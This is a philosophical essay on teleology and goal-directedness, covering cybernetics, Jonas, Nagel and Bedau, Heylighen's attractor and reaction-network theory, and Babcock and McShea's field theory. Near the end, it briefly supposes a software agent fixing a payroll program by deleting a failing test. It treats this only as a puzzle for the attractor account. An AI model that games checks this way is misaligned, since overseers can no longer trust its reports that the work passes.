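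A pilot on the quay still differs from a guidance unit on a workbench. If the ship breaks down, a pilot who wants to get to Rotterdam can catch a train, because steering is only one way to get there. The guidance unit can only turn a rudder. I suspect this difference is much of what makes the example persuasive.

Jonas uses this difference in a further argument against a cybernetician who might place the purpose in the pilot and then claim the same for the mechanism that replaces him. As Nahas reports, Jonas replies that keeping the ship on course is only a means to a greater end, which a description of inputs and outputs leaves out. If the pilot is just following orders, the cybernetic description fits better, and Jonas says that the pilot is then acting as a robot (the word comes from the Czech for forced labour). But then somebody has to explain the commander's purpose, and the explanation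 cannot stop until it reaches "the ends by which we live".

I think the best cybernetic answer is to accept this chain of ends and build it out of feedback loops. In *Living Control Systems*, a collection of papers applying control theory to psychology, Powers (1989) describes loops in which a comparator compares what the system senses with a reference signal specifying what it is to sense. One loop can set the reference signal for another. On the ship, an outer loop compares the present position with the harbour and sets a heading, while an inner loop compares the compass with that heading and moves the rudder. If ice blocks the harbour, a loop above both can choose another port.

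In a living pilot, the chain could end with conditions that the body must keep within limits, such as its temperature and the oxygen in its blood. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, the physiologist Walter Cannon thought the involuntary nervous system kept such conditions steady. Wiener extended the idea to voluntary movement, which controls things outside the body. On this view, the pilot differs from an autopilot in having many more feedback loops, some of which he needs to stay alive.

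This is a good reply to the claim that organisation cannot create purpose, but it implies that a torpedo is at best a fragment of a purposeful system, because it has nothing above its homing loop. Jonas can also object that keeping a variable steady is not the same as caring about it. The example of the pilot can't settle this dispute, because both sides agree that he cares. They disagree about whether his caring is anything more than very complicated organisation.

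The walking-away test is harder to apply to the software agent that is repairing the payroll program. The company can move the trained model to another job, but the payroll goal does not go with it. The goal stays in the written task and the record of the work so far. These do nothing until a model reads them, but if the company gives them to a different model, the repair can continue.

### Searching for something that does not exist

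Taylor also objected that a goal cannot always be a correlation with another object. King Arthur's knights searched for the Holy Grail, although there was no Grail for them to be correlated with. An organism growing towards its adult form raises a similar problem, since the adult does not exist yet. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler took up the difficulty with the example of a cat that waits for a mouse outside an empty hole, with no signal from a mouse to guide it.

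When a goal is merely absent, we can say what would have happened if it had been present. The cat would have pounced if a mouse had come out, and a torpedo in an empty sea would have turned towards a ship. But some goals are impossible. Suppose a program is looking for a fraction whose square is exactly 2, which the ancient Greeks proved does not exist. The program starts with 3/2 and improves each guess by averaging it with 2 divided by the guess, which gives 17/12, then 577/408. The squares of these three guesses are too big by 1/4, 1/144 and 1/166,464. Each correction responds to the remaining error, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Saying what would have happened if the fraction had existed does not help much, because it could not have existed.

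A better reply puts the standard inside the system. The program contains the number 2, compares each square with it, and would stop if the difference were zero. In Powers's loops, the reference signal is the standard, and it can exist whether or not anything outside matches it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes a related point about looking for misplaced car keys. The search is guided by past experience rather than by the future event of finding the keys, so it can go on in the same way even if a thief has already taken them. The essay separates two components of the notion of a final cause and argues that the one connected with negative feedback breaks no rule of science.

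When the object of a goal is missing, Nahas takes the explanation to require an appeal, at least in part, to something within the system, such as a representation of the Grail in a knight's nervous system. This solves the problem of the missing object but changes the theory, because the goal is no longer just a relation between the system and its surroundings, and finding it takes more than comparing inputs with outputs. The account also needs to explain what makes a state in the knight's brain a standard for the Grail rather than for any gold cup. The obvious answer appeals to what he believes about the Grail, which returns us to Taylor's definition.

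### Which systems contain feedback?

Intuitions about feedback are less reliable than they seem. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that the two sides had been arguing about behaviourism and the word "teleological" while both largely accepted the concept of feedback intuitively.

Suppose a leaky tank gains six litres of water every minute and loses half of what it held at the start of that minute. It settles at 12 litres. If someone fills it to 22 litres, it will contain 17 litres a minute later, then 14.5, then 13.25. Its distance from 12 litres halves each minute, just as the error does in a feedback machine that corrects half of it at each step. The tank also has a causal circle, since the amount of water affects the outflow and the outflow affects the amount of water. If that is enough for negative feedback, a leaky tank behaves teleologically.

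*The Engineering of Purpose* explains feedback with a flush toilet. When the tank empties, a float sinks and opens a valve. As the tank refills, the float rises until it closes the valve. The toilet tank and the leaky tank both recover their level after a disturbance. But if the inflow doubles, the leaky tank settles at 24 litres, while the toilet tank fills faster and stops at about the same level as before, because the position of the float determines when the valve shuts. This difference is a reasonable way to tell control from mere settling, though it is a matter of degree, since a leak in the toilet tank would lower its level slightly too.

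The opposite problem also occurs, where two devices behave alike but only one contains feedback. *The Engineering of Purpose* relates that Harold Black of Bell Laboratories was trying to design amplifiers for undersea telephone cables in 1927. The amplifiers' vacuum tubes would weaken year by year on the ocean floor, so he gave the amplifiers far more amplification than they needed and used negative feedback to cancel most of it.

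Suppose the tubes multiply a signal by 100, and the amplifier subtracts 9% of its output from its input. Then

output = 100 × (input − 0.09 × output),

so the output is 10 times the input. A plain amplifier that multiplies by 10 gives the same results, and nobody could tell the two apart by comparing signals in with signals out. Now let the tubes in both lose half their strength. The plain amplifier multiplies by only 5, while the one with feedback still multiplies by about 9.1.

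So one can test for feedback, but only by weakening the tubes or waiting for them to age. Rosenblueth and colleagues define input so broadly that they could count a change in the tubes as one. But an experimenter who changes the tubes is already investigating how the parts contribute to the result. Whether a system contains feedback depends on its internal connections, which its ordinary behaviour may not reveal. This is a difficulty for Rosenblueth and colleagues' theory, which defines teleological behaviour by feedback but sets internal structure aside.

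### The missing agent

Nahas places Jonas among several French and German critics of cybernetics who reached similar conclusions. They thought a goal must belong to an agent, and that cybernetics could not account for purpose because cyberneticians avoided saying what kind of thing was behaving. Some cyberneticians also had doubts. Ralph Gerard, a physiologist, said at one of their conferences that they had started in an "as if" spirit and then begun to talk in an "is" idiom, though what they were saying had not changed much. The philosopher Raymond Ruyer accepted that feedback simulates teleology, but asked whether the result was a true likeness or a caricature.

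The trembling patient in the 1943 paper illustrates what the critics thought feedback left out. The hand's growing swings count as a failure because the patient is trying to drink. A cybernetician can reply that the loop has its own measure of failure, since the error grows when it should shrink. But a loop that spills the water follows its equations just as well as one that doesn't, so something besides the equations has to make a smaller error better, as thirst does for the patient.

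Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher trained in medicine, held that a sick organism departs from an average and also tries to establish a new way of living within its reduced limits. He thought machines could not do this because their purposes were rigid, and concluded that "there is no mechanical pathology". His student Gilbert Simondon argued that stability is a means for an organism, which also reorganises itself and invents new internal structures. Simondon would therefore have rejected the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's comparison of the body's vital variables to dials that a ship's crew must keep within a certain range.

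Some of this criticism applies less well to newer machines. A program that learns changes its internal structure, and a software agent that finds a tool missing can often write a replacement, so flexibility no longer separates organisms from machines as clearly as it did in the 1950s. The question of whose goal it is remains more relevant, because an agent can be very inventive in pursuing a result that makes no difference to it.

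Nahas goes further than the claim that cybernetics left something out, arguing that no model based on artefacts can explain intrinsic purpose. Such a model, he says, can by definition supply only extrinsic purpose, which presupposes an agent with purposes of its own. I find it convincing that extrinsic purpose presupposes such an agent, because if everything got its purposes from something else, it is hard to see where any of them came from. But the definition does not show that a model based on artefacts cannot explain intrinsic purpose. A pump can help to explain the heart even though engineers make pumps and nobody made the heart. In the same way, a torpedo might help to explain how a cat pursues a mouse, wherever the torpedo got its target. Nor can a definition rule out that an artefact might also come to have ends that its makers did not give it.

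Jonas was confident about organisms for a different reason. He believed that we recognise purpose in other living things because we know it from our own lives, and that a disembodied observer who examined metabolism would miss its meaning. "Life can be known only by life," he wrote. Nahas does not follow him, because appealing to first-person experience is hard to combine with a scientific account of agency. It would also mean that the bystander watching the car could never establish by watching whether a mechanism at the wheel had a purpose. Nahas concedes, however, that even for organisms the critics did not explain what goals would add if a biologist could already describe every cause at work in an animal.

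## Can purpose arise from relations among processes?

Jonas looked for a part of the torpedo that aimed at the ship and found none. Other writers of the time thought that no single part had to aim at it. Gerd Sommerhoff, in a 1950 book on theoretical biology, and the philosophers R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to describe goal-directed behaviour in terms that would apply to people, embryos and missiles. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) quotes Nagel's statement that a system is goal-directed "in virtue of the organization of its parts".

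Some accounts treat persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directed behaviour. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change in a way that brings the blood back towards 90%. This behaviour is persistent because, within limits, the system compensates for disturbances. It is also plastic, because the blood can reach 90% from above or below and through different combinations of kidney and muscle activity. Braithwaite gave most weight to plasticity.

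Sommerhoff and Nagel added a condition, which Nagel called orthogonality, that each variable must be able to take any value within limits, whatever values the others have at that moment. Nagel's example is Watt's governor. If an engineer disconnects it from the steam engine, its arms can spread to any width at any engine speed. The spread and the speed vary together only when the governor is connected, and then each change in speed produces a compensating change in the steam supply.

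These marks can distinguish a goal from a function. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with artificial lights can establish that their goal is to keep the light around them fairly constant. But Okasha thinks the behaviour probably evolved because it helps them avoid something like predators, which would make avoiding them the behaviour's function.

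### A marble in a bowl

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it returns there if nudged. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal. Nagel saw that without a further condition his description would fit "well nigh all processes", and the concept would no longer distinguish some processes from others.

Orthogonality was supposed to exclude the marble, because the force pulling it back depends directly on its distance from the centre, so the two can't vary independently. Bedau tries several versions of the condition and finds counterexamples to each. If the condition requires only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the length of the band while gravity pulls on the bob. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel bob with a magnet underneath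 it qualifies. Requiring the restoring forces to work together would exclude the bob and magnet, but it would also exclude the system that regulates water in the blood, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water and not to each other.

In a later version, Nagel required the balance between disturbance and correction to come from the way the system is put together, not just from laws of nature. The governor meets this requirement because unhooking it destroys the balance. Bedau replies that smashing the bowl also destroys the balance, so the marble meets it too. Nagel could answer that an unhooked governor is still a governor, with arms that spread, whereas a broken bowl leaves no separate correcting part. That difference is real, but it seems to concern how the two systems can be taken apart, and it is not obvious why having a goal should depend on that.

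Bedau concludes that no extra machinery would make the marble goal-directed, because its behaviour brings no benefit. He imagines an animal with a marble-and-bowl organ that helps it keep its balance. The marble rolls exactly as before, but now it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. The benefit has to go to something with interests of its own, such as a plant, which is better off with water. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but Bedau denies that the water is good for the whirlpool.

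### Far from equilibrium

Francis Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* instead adds a condition about energy, defining a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule for how one state leads to the next. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that the system moves towards from many starting points and stays in unless disturbed. The states that lead to it make up its basin.

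Heylighen and Beigi (2018), in *Mind outside Brain*, give an example of a system with nine states. State V leads to W and then to G, while E leads to F and then to G. X leads to Y and then to Z, and U leads to Z. G and Z are attractors, because nothing leads out of them. If a disturbance sends the system from E to W instead of F, it still reaches G, which is persistence. It also reaches G from four different starting points, which is plasticity. But a disturbance that pushes it from G's basin into X will send it to Z.

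So far this also fits the marble. In *Goal-directedness*, a cybernetics entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn distinguish goal-directed systems from stable ones like the marble. A stable system returns to its equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed system must act to reach and keep its goal, "which would not be an equilibrium otherwise".

The marble fails this test because it needs no energy to stay at the bottom of the bowl, and the rubber-band pendulum fails for the same reason. The thermostat passes, at least if the system includes the house and the furnace. When the house is at 20 degrees and the street is at 5, heat leaks out constantly, and the house would cool to 5 degrees if the furnace didn't burn fuel to replace it. When the street is also at 20, the furnace burns no fuel, and a strict reading of the test would imply that the goal disappears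 until the street cools in the evening. It makes more sense to apply the test across the range of weather the house is exposed to.

But much simpler things also pass. The leaky tank passes because it stays at 12 litres only while water flows in. Bedau's most elaborate pendulum hangs above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. If the magnet stood to one side, the pendulum would pass too, because the magnet would hold the bob away from the vertical for as long as the water ran. Yet Bedau's verdict that the pendulum has no goal would be just as plausible.

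The leaky tank and the toilet tank differ in which disturbances they can recover from. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) distinguishes three kinds. A state perturbation changes the quantities in a system, such as when someone adds a bucket of water to a tank. A process perturbation changes the rates of processes, such as when water flows into a tank faster or the air outside a heated house gets colder. A structural perturbation adds or removes components or processes. The leaky tank returns to its old level only after a state perturbation.

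The simplest example from Busseniers and colleagues works like the leaky tank. A substance enters at a constant rate and disappears at a rate proportional to the amount present. They write that the level at which it settles "can be seen as a goal". If the rates change, this level changes too, but they point out that the substance still moves towards a definite level.

### Starting from processes

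The house, the marble and the tank are ordinary objects that change, but Heylighen wants to start with the changes and build objects out of them. In his chapter *Relational agency* (2023), he proposes replacing an ontology of objects, which takes objects to be what basically exists, with one of agents, networks and processes. In *Relational Agency and the New Paradigm for Prosocial Organization* (2026), he describes agency as a "relational achievement" that comes from sustained interaction with other agents and the environment, rather than an intrinsic property of isolated entities.

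The smallest unit is a condition-action rule, which states that one condition leads to another. Heylighen and Beigi's examples include the burning of methane, a person greeting a friend, and a thermostat that switches on the heating when the temperature is below 21 degrees. An agent is something that a process needs but does not change. They write this as

A + X → A + Y,

where the agent A turns the condition X into the condition Y. A catalyst does this in chemistry. A challenge is a disturbance from outside that the agent does not control but may be able to deal with, as the thermostat deals with a draught. Rules form a network when the result of one supplies a condition for another.

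A defender of an entity-based account can fairly ask whether this gets rid of the entity, since the thermostat still appears on both sides of the arrow and the rule about 21 degrees reads very much like a description of one of its powers. Heylighen and Beigi answer that a complex agent is itself a network. A bacterium appears on both sides of its rules only because the reactions inside it keep rebuilding it. This is a good answer for the bacterium, but nothing rebuilds the thermostat. It lasts because metal and plastic last, and the rule presupposes this durability.

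### Closure and self-maintenance

Heylighen's group uses chemical organisation theory to work out which networks keep themselves going. Peter Dittrich and Pietro Speroni di Fenizio developed the theory, and *Chemical Organization Theory* (Peter and Ibrahim, 2026) reviews it. The theory starts with a list of "species", which need not be chemicals, and a list of reactions that turn some species into others.

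A set of species is closed if the reactions that can run on its members produce nothing outside the set. If a and b react to make c, the set {a, b} is not closed. This is narrower than organisational closure, which concerns parts that constrain a system's processes.

A set of species is self-maintaining if all its reactions can run together without a net loss of any member. A table S records how many units of each species a single run of each reaction adds or removes, and a list v records how often each reaction runs. The set is self-maintaining if some v with only positive entries gives an Sv with no negative entries.

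A set of reactions can remake every species it uses up and still run down, if it makes less than it consumes. Busseniers and colleagues give the example of two reactions, 2a → b and b → a. Eight units of a make four of b, which make only four of a, and so on until a single a is left with nothing to react with.

In this theory, an organisation is a set of species that is both closed and self-maintaining. The main theorem is that whenever a network is at a fixed point, where no amount is changing, the species present form an organisation. The set must be closed, because otherwise some absent species would be appearing and its amount would be changing. It must also be self-maintaining, because if every amount is steady, the reactions are already running at rates that cause no net loss.

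The converse does not hold, because an organisation need not have a fixed point. Busseniers and colleagues also warn that the theory does not predict whether a network will reach a fixed point or stay near one after a small disturbance. This is a serious gap in a theory of goals, since recovering from disturbance was one of the marks of a goal. They therefore work out how several small networks change over time, assuming that each reaction's rate is proportional to the product of the amounts it uses.

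In one network, species a turns into b and b turns back into a. After a disturbance, the ratio of a to b recovers, but if someone adds more a, the total stays higher. In a second network, b also produces a third species, x, and a removes it. The level of x depends on the ratio of a to b and not on the amount of either, so it recovers when the ratio does. Busseniers and colleagues also show that adding two suitable reactions to the original pair makes the levels of a and b recover, not just their ratio, so a change in structure makes the network better at resisting changes of state.

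Their results also include an organisation that a small disturbance can destroy. Suppose a copies itself with the help of a catalyst c and also decays. The set {a, c} is an organisation, but the amount of a holds steady only at one exact level of c. With slightly more c, a grows without limit, and with slightly less, a dies out. Busseniers and colleagues hypothesise that self-maintaining networks usually recover when their species all influence one another, which a and c do not.

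The network in which a and b turn into each other raises a different problem. In a sealed flask, two such substances settle into ordinary chemical equilibrium and, like the marble in the bowl, need no energy to stay there. So the definition of an organisation does not include the condition that was supposed to exclude the marble. Busseniers and colleagues list a measure of entropy among the things their theory still needs.

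### A network that recovers

The following network has three reactions. A supply s flows in at a rate of 2. One unit of s and one of a make two units of a, at a rate equal to s times a. And a decays at a rate equal to the amount of a. The amounts therefore change as follows:

rate of change of s = 2 − sa

rate of change of a = sa − a = a(s − 1)

If any a is present, both rates of change are zero only when s = 1 and a = 2. At that point, in each unit of time, 2 units of s flow in, the second reaction uses up 2 units of s and adds 2 units of a, and 2 units of a decay.

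If something removes half of a, the remaining a uses only 1 unit of s per unit of time, so s builds up. Once s is above 1, a grows faster than it decays.

| Time after the loss | s | a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

It overshoots a little and settles. The same thing happens after a loss of any size, as long as some a is left. The quantity s − ln s + a − 2 ln a, where ln is the natural logarithm, is lowest at s = 1, a = 2. Along every path, it falls at the rate 2(s − 1)²/s, which is never negative. This quantity is like the height of a marble in a bowl. Unlike the marble, the network needs a constant supply, but the shape of the bowl doesn't show this.

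If all of a disappears, it never comes back, because making a requires a. The supply then keeps growing by 2 units per unit of time. In the theory's terms, {s, a} is an organisation, and so is {s}, since s keeps arriving and nothing in that set uses it up. Losing all of a moves the network from {s, a} to {s}, which has no fixed point. A fire with a steady supply of fuel behaves roughly this way, since it can recover from burning low but not from going out.

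The network's goal can also be hard to identify. If the inflow doubles to 4, the network settles at s = 1 and a = 4. It has failed if the goal was to keep a at 2, but succeeded if the goal was only for a to survive. It has also succeeded if the goal was to keep s at 1, and like the thermostat, it has done so despite a process perturbation. Busseniers and colleagues allow all three goals, since they count end-states, patterns of behaviour and lasting structures as possible goals. The attractor can therefore be definite while the choice of goal remains open.

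We also can't tell from an attractor whose goal it is. Peter and Ibrahim describe a model of HIV infection that contains similar reactions. Healthy cells arrive at a steady rate, an infected cell and a healthy cell become two infected cells, and infected cells die. The model also has immune cells, and its three organisations are health, infection without an immune response, and infection with one. In a simulation that starts from infection without a response, adding immune precursor cells produces killer cells, but with the chosen rates both kinds die away and the system returns to infection without a response. This infection persists, resists a disturbance and depends on a constant supply of new cells, so on the attractor account it looks like a goal, even though it is certainly not the patient's goal.

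### A running program

The theory from Heylighen's group extends beyond chemistry. According to CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)*, a successful model would suggest that goal-directedness self-organises from any sufficiently rich set of interactions, including informational ones, so it is reasonable to ask what the theory implies about a computer program.

The program that looks for a fraction whose square is 2 has an attractor if it rounds each guess to, say, ten digits. It settles at about 1.414213562 from any ordinary positive starting guess, and if a fault changes the guess halfway through, the next few steps correct it. The condition about energy adds little here, because every running program is far from equilibrium in the sense that a computer uses power whatever it is running, and its main memory usually has to refresh its contents many times a second to keep them.

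A program frozen in an endless loop has also entered an attractor, a set of states that it does not leave. It does not respond to the keyboard or mouse, so it resists disturbance extremely well. Yet hardly anyone would say that it has reached its goal. Nagel's interest in parts that compensate for one another helps distinguish this case from the calculation. In the calculation, the size and direction of each correction depend on the error, whereas the frozen program does the same thing whatever happens. This is a good reason to treat them differently, but finding it requires looking at how the program responds, as well as whether it has an attractor.

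Whether a program maintains itself depends on which reactions the modeller lists. If the code is listed only as an agent that turns inputs into outputs, it automatically counts as self-maintaining, because nothing uses it up. If the list also includes disk failures and people deleting files, most programs cannot replace what is lost. But engineers sometimes run two processes that check on each other, so that if either crashes, the other restarts it. The pair is an organisation, and like the network above, it can recover from a partial loss but not a total one. If this kind of recovery is enough for a goal of self-maintenance, then a few lines of code can have that goal.

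The software agent repairing the payroll program fits Heylighen's scheme quite well. The language model reads the record of the work so far and adds to it without being changed itself, so it is an agent in his sense. The system moves towards the state in which all the tests pass, from many different faults and by many different routes. One of those routes is deleting the test that keeps failing, and the attractor account gives no grounds for calling it a mistake. But the loop stops when the tests pass, and if a programmer breaks something later, nothing repairs it. The state therefore attracts the system only while the agent is running, whereas the thermostat, though much simpler, goes on correcting the temperature once the room is warm.

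### Are there too many agents?

The intentional stance is Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Heylighen and Beigi see no formal criterion for when this stance is appropriate, so they extend it to all systems. They suggest predicting where a ball will end up on a hill by assuming that it "desires to be at the bottom", and they describe a radioactive atom as deciding when to decay. Extending the stance this far is hard to reconcile with the definition of a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, because a ball at rest at the foot of a hill is not far from equilibrium.

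Their main argument is mathematical. Physicists can describe a falling stone as responding to a force or as minimising its potential energy, and the two descriptions are equivalent. Heylighen and Beigi hold that the same is true of dynamical systems in general. But if every such system can be described as pursuing an optimum, describing a thermostat that way reveals nothing special about thermostats.

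They also argue that on a hill covered with stones and trees, the ball's supposed desire predicts the outcome better than trying to calculate every bounce. But a physicist can predict from friction and potential energy that the ball will stop somewhere low, without calculating every bounce. This physical account also allows for the ball getting stuck in a gully halfway down.

The attractor account does not need the intentional stance to find attractors. The network with s and a returns to the same point however anyone describes it. The intentional stance comes in when someone calls that attractor a desire. *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes* similarly starts with a whole universe of interactions, assumes no system in advance, and counts any organisation that emerges as a system. This partly fills a gap in the 1943 paper, which gave no rule for separating an object from its surroundings.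 People still choose which species and reactions to include, and leaving out the wear on a disk can make a fragile program appear self-maintaining, but others can check that choice against the facts.

That still leaves goals almost everywhere. Nagel would have thought this fatal, because he wanted a concept that separated some processes from others. He and Mayr both assumed that they could recognise goal-directed things, apart from a few hard cases, and tested their theories against those judgements. Okasha is less sure that such judgements can be trusted. He doubts that the things people judge to be goal-directed form a natural kind, partly because biologists do not use "goal-directed" as a technical term. Heylighen could therefore say that common sense is wrong about the tank, but he would still need to explain why a cat seems so much more goal-directed than a tank.

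His best explanation is that resilience comes in degrees. Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022), in *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks in the origin and evolution*, accept that flames and convection cells maintain themselves, but describe them as much less resilient than living things, which also have feedback, reserves and several ways of producing the same resource. Heylighen and Busseniers (2022), in *Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks*, add that a system must be able to recognise disturbances and compensate for them to survive in a changing environment. They base this on the cybernetic law of requisite variety, under which a system needs, roughly, at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must counter. By this standard, the software agent does much better than a thermostat that controls only a furnace, which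 does badly because it can't cool a room on a hot afternoon.

Resilience measures how strongly a system maintains a state, though, and the simulated infection and the frozen program also maintain theirs strongly. Bedau would still ask whether maintaining the state benefits anything. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama also treat goals as attractors, but as temporary ones that must fit into the self-maintenance of a living agent. The thermostat's 20 degrees would not qualify as a goal, because the thermostat does not depend on the room being warm.

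## Does a goal come from a thing's surroundings?

Calling a state an attractor does not explain what turns a particular torpedo or bacterium round when it strays. In *An externalist teleology* (2021), Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, look for the explanation outside the thing that has the goal. Their view, which they call field theory, describes a goal-directed thing as a small entity moving inside a much larger physical structure, or field. A torpedo moves through sound spreading from a ship, and a bacterium swims through food diffusing in water.

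Plasticity and persistence follow from the field's size. The ship's sound reaches the torpedo wherever the navy releases it within range, so the torpedo can reach the ship from many starting points. If a current drags it off course, the sound is there too and turns it back. Babcock and McShea write in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (2023) that "the riddle in time is solved by extension in space", meaning that the torpedo is guided by sound already around it rather than by anything in the future.

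The bacterium *E. coli* shows how little steering this takes. It swims in a straight run, tumbles until it faces a random direction, and runs again. Its runs last longer when the concentration of food is increasing. Suppose it can only go left or right, with equal chances, and that it runs 2 units towards the food but only 1 unit away from it. It then gets half a unit closer per run on average, so if something pushes it 10 units away, it makes up the distance in about 20 runs. If the gradient disappears, runs in both directions are equally long, so on average the bacterium no longer makes up any of the distance.

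Babcock and McShea take their idea of a field mainly from developmental biology. Almost any physical structure qualifies if it surrounds smaller things and affects them consistently, including an advertising campaign and the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic. Each mosquito is much smaller than a caribou, but at their summer peak the mosquitoes together weigh roughly 96 million pounds, and the herds drift towards places with fewer mosquitoes. They contrast the direction a field gives with lateral direction, a push from something of about the same size, as when one billiard ball hits another. Such a push can knock a thing off its path but does not bring it back.

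They call fields relational because nothing is a field by itself. They consider three levels at a time: the goal-directed entity, the field above it and the mechanisms inside it. A cell in an embryo is part of a tissue's mechanism, but it is also a field for the smaller structures it contains. Investigators choose which three levels to study, but the cell surrounds its contents whichever levels they choose, so the relation does not depend on an observer.

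The theory is externalist because the direction comes from outside the thing it directs. Aristotle allowed this for artefacts, which get their ends from a craftsman, but he thought animals and plants had an inner source of change. Babcock and McShea think this division was a mistake. On their view, all goal-directed things resemble Aristotle's artefacts, except that the outside source is usually a physical field rather than somebody's intention. The source only has to be outside the guided entity, which may itself be part of an organism. For example, a chemical gradient inside an embryo can be outside the cells it directs. Babcock and McShea claim to have found a regularity in how goal-directed systems work, not necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal.

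### A sunflower, a beetle and a car

Young sunflowers follow the sun during the day. The light provides the direction, and the plant detects it and grows faster on one side, which tilts the head. If an animal bends the plant the wrong way, the light is still there and the plant turns back. Babcock and McShea cite greenhouse experiments in which sunflowers stopped moving from east to west when the light source was fixed.

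These experiments suggest that the plant's internal clock does not keep the daily movement going on its own. But the experiments fixed the field in place rather than removing it, so a sunflower that keeps facing a lamp may still be reaching its goal. Sunflowers also turn back towards the east at night, when there is no sun to follow, so the clock must supply some of the direction. Field theory allows for this, since Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, count daily rhythms among the processes that fields inside an organism can keep going for a while without sunlight.

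A dung beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. It steers by a stable reference in the sky, which, depending on the species, may be polarised light (light whose waves vibrate mainly in one plane) or the Milky Way. The beetle uses its eyes, brain and legs to detect this reference and follow it. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea trace the signal from the optic lobe to the central complex, a part of the brain where researchers have linked certain neurons to "celestial snapshots". When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the night sky, the beetles became disoriented, while beetles that could see the Milky Way walked straight. This experiment did remove the field, and the theory predicts the disorientation that followed.

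Polarised light in the sky lets a dung beetle keep a bearing, so that if a stone pushes it half a metre sideways, it can carry on along a parallel line. But the light contains no information about where the dung pile is, and it would guide a beetle back to the pile just as reliably. The bearing leads away from the pile because of where the beetle started and what its brain has stored. Babcock and McShea's claim that only the polarised light carries the information about where the pile is and which way to walk is therefore too strong.

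Babcock and McShea's main example of a machine is the self-driving car. A passenger chooses a destination and satellite signals guide the car there, while sensors detect potholes and pedestrians, and the brakes and steering respond. For contrast, they imagine a car with neither satellite navigation nor sensors. Its engineers have programmed every movement of the wheel, brake and accelerator for trips from any of 1,000 starting points to any of 1,000 destinations, which makes a million sets of instructions. If the car starts anywhere else, it does not arrive. If a pothole turns it by just 1 degree, it will be about 17 metres off its line after a kilometre, and nothing will correct the error. Babcock and McShea think it "pretty much impossible" as engineering for such a system to have goals, though not logically impossible.

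Babcock and McShea's comparison removes more than the satellite signal. A car that loses the signal in a tunnel but keeps its sensors and a map can count its wheel rotations and recognise the next junction. They could reply that the light from the junction is a field too. That is fair, but then it is hard to think of a sensor that doesn't detect a field. The satellites also supply less than the example suggests. They broadcast the same signals to every car, and each car's receiver uses them to calculate its position. Software then uses a map to work out where to go.

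In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) compare an old mechanical watch, which stays slow until someone resets it, with a watch that corrects itself using a signal from a phone. The signal supplies the right time, which is the value the watch is supposed to reach. The second watch's field therefore supplies more than the satellites, which give only the car's position, or the sky, which gives only a bearing.

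### Are genes an inner nature?

An oak and a maple can grow side by side in the same soil and still become different trees. Such differences were part of the appeal of Aristotle's idea of inner natures, and people now usually explain them by genes. Babcock and McShea respond by distinguishing mechanism from guidance. Genes produce the substances an embryo needs, but the genes in one cell contain no information about where that cell is in the embryo. Large chemical gradients provide that information. In an early fruit fly embryo, for example, gradients of messenger RNA, which carries copies of genetic instructions, guide how the body divides into segments and where the head and limbs form.

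Babcock and McShea also describe experiments on flatworms by the biologist Michael Levin. After a worm lost its head and tail, changing the electrical state of the remaining piece could make it grow a head at each end. When researchers cut off both heads, two heads grew back, although the worm's genes had not changed.

The flatworms make it hard to treat genes as a complete plan of the body, but they do not show that the gradients alone supply the goal. Babcock and McShea accept that whether an embryo becomes a monkey or a bat depends mainly on its genes. The genes therefore help explain why an embryo grows a wing, though a gradient may explain how a cell gets to the right place in it.

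They reply that natural selection, which they treat as the work of a vast ecological field, shaped both the genes and the gradients. Yet McShea writes on his research page on teleology that selection does not guide a cell or a bacterium from moment to moment. The surroundings of a bat's ancestors may explain how bats came to develop as they do. But a field is supposed to turn a stray cell back, and those surroundings are not present in the womb to do so.

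### What would make a machine want something?

In *Machine wanting* (2013), McShea starts from the claim that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not ideas or propositions. A chain of logic can only end in a proposition, so it cannot end in a want. The argument goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. If it is raining and a woman is outdoors without shelter, it follows that she will get wet, but not that she will mind. McShea's research page gives another example, in which a bear charges at a purely logical being. The being works out that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing because it has no fear and no wish to survive.

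McShea concludes that no machine of pure logic will ever want anything or be goal-directed. He believes that all goal-directed systems share a structure in which a smaller part moves inside a larger field that directs it but leaves it some freedom, and that a machine would need this structure to want something. In people, the part that produces behaviour would probably lie within a neural field. Someone walking to the post office may stop to chat to a neighbour or step aside for a dog, but wanting to post the letter brings them back to their route each time. McShea and Babcock admit that the neural field is speculative. They say that nothing known in neurobiology contradicts it, but that it lacks positive support.

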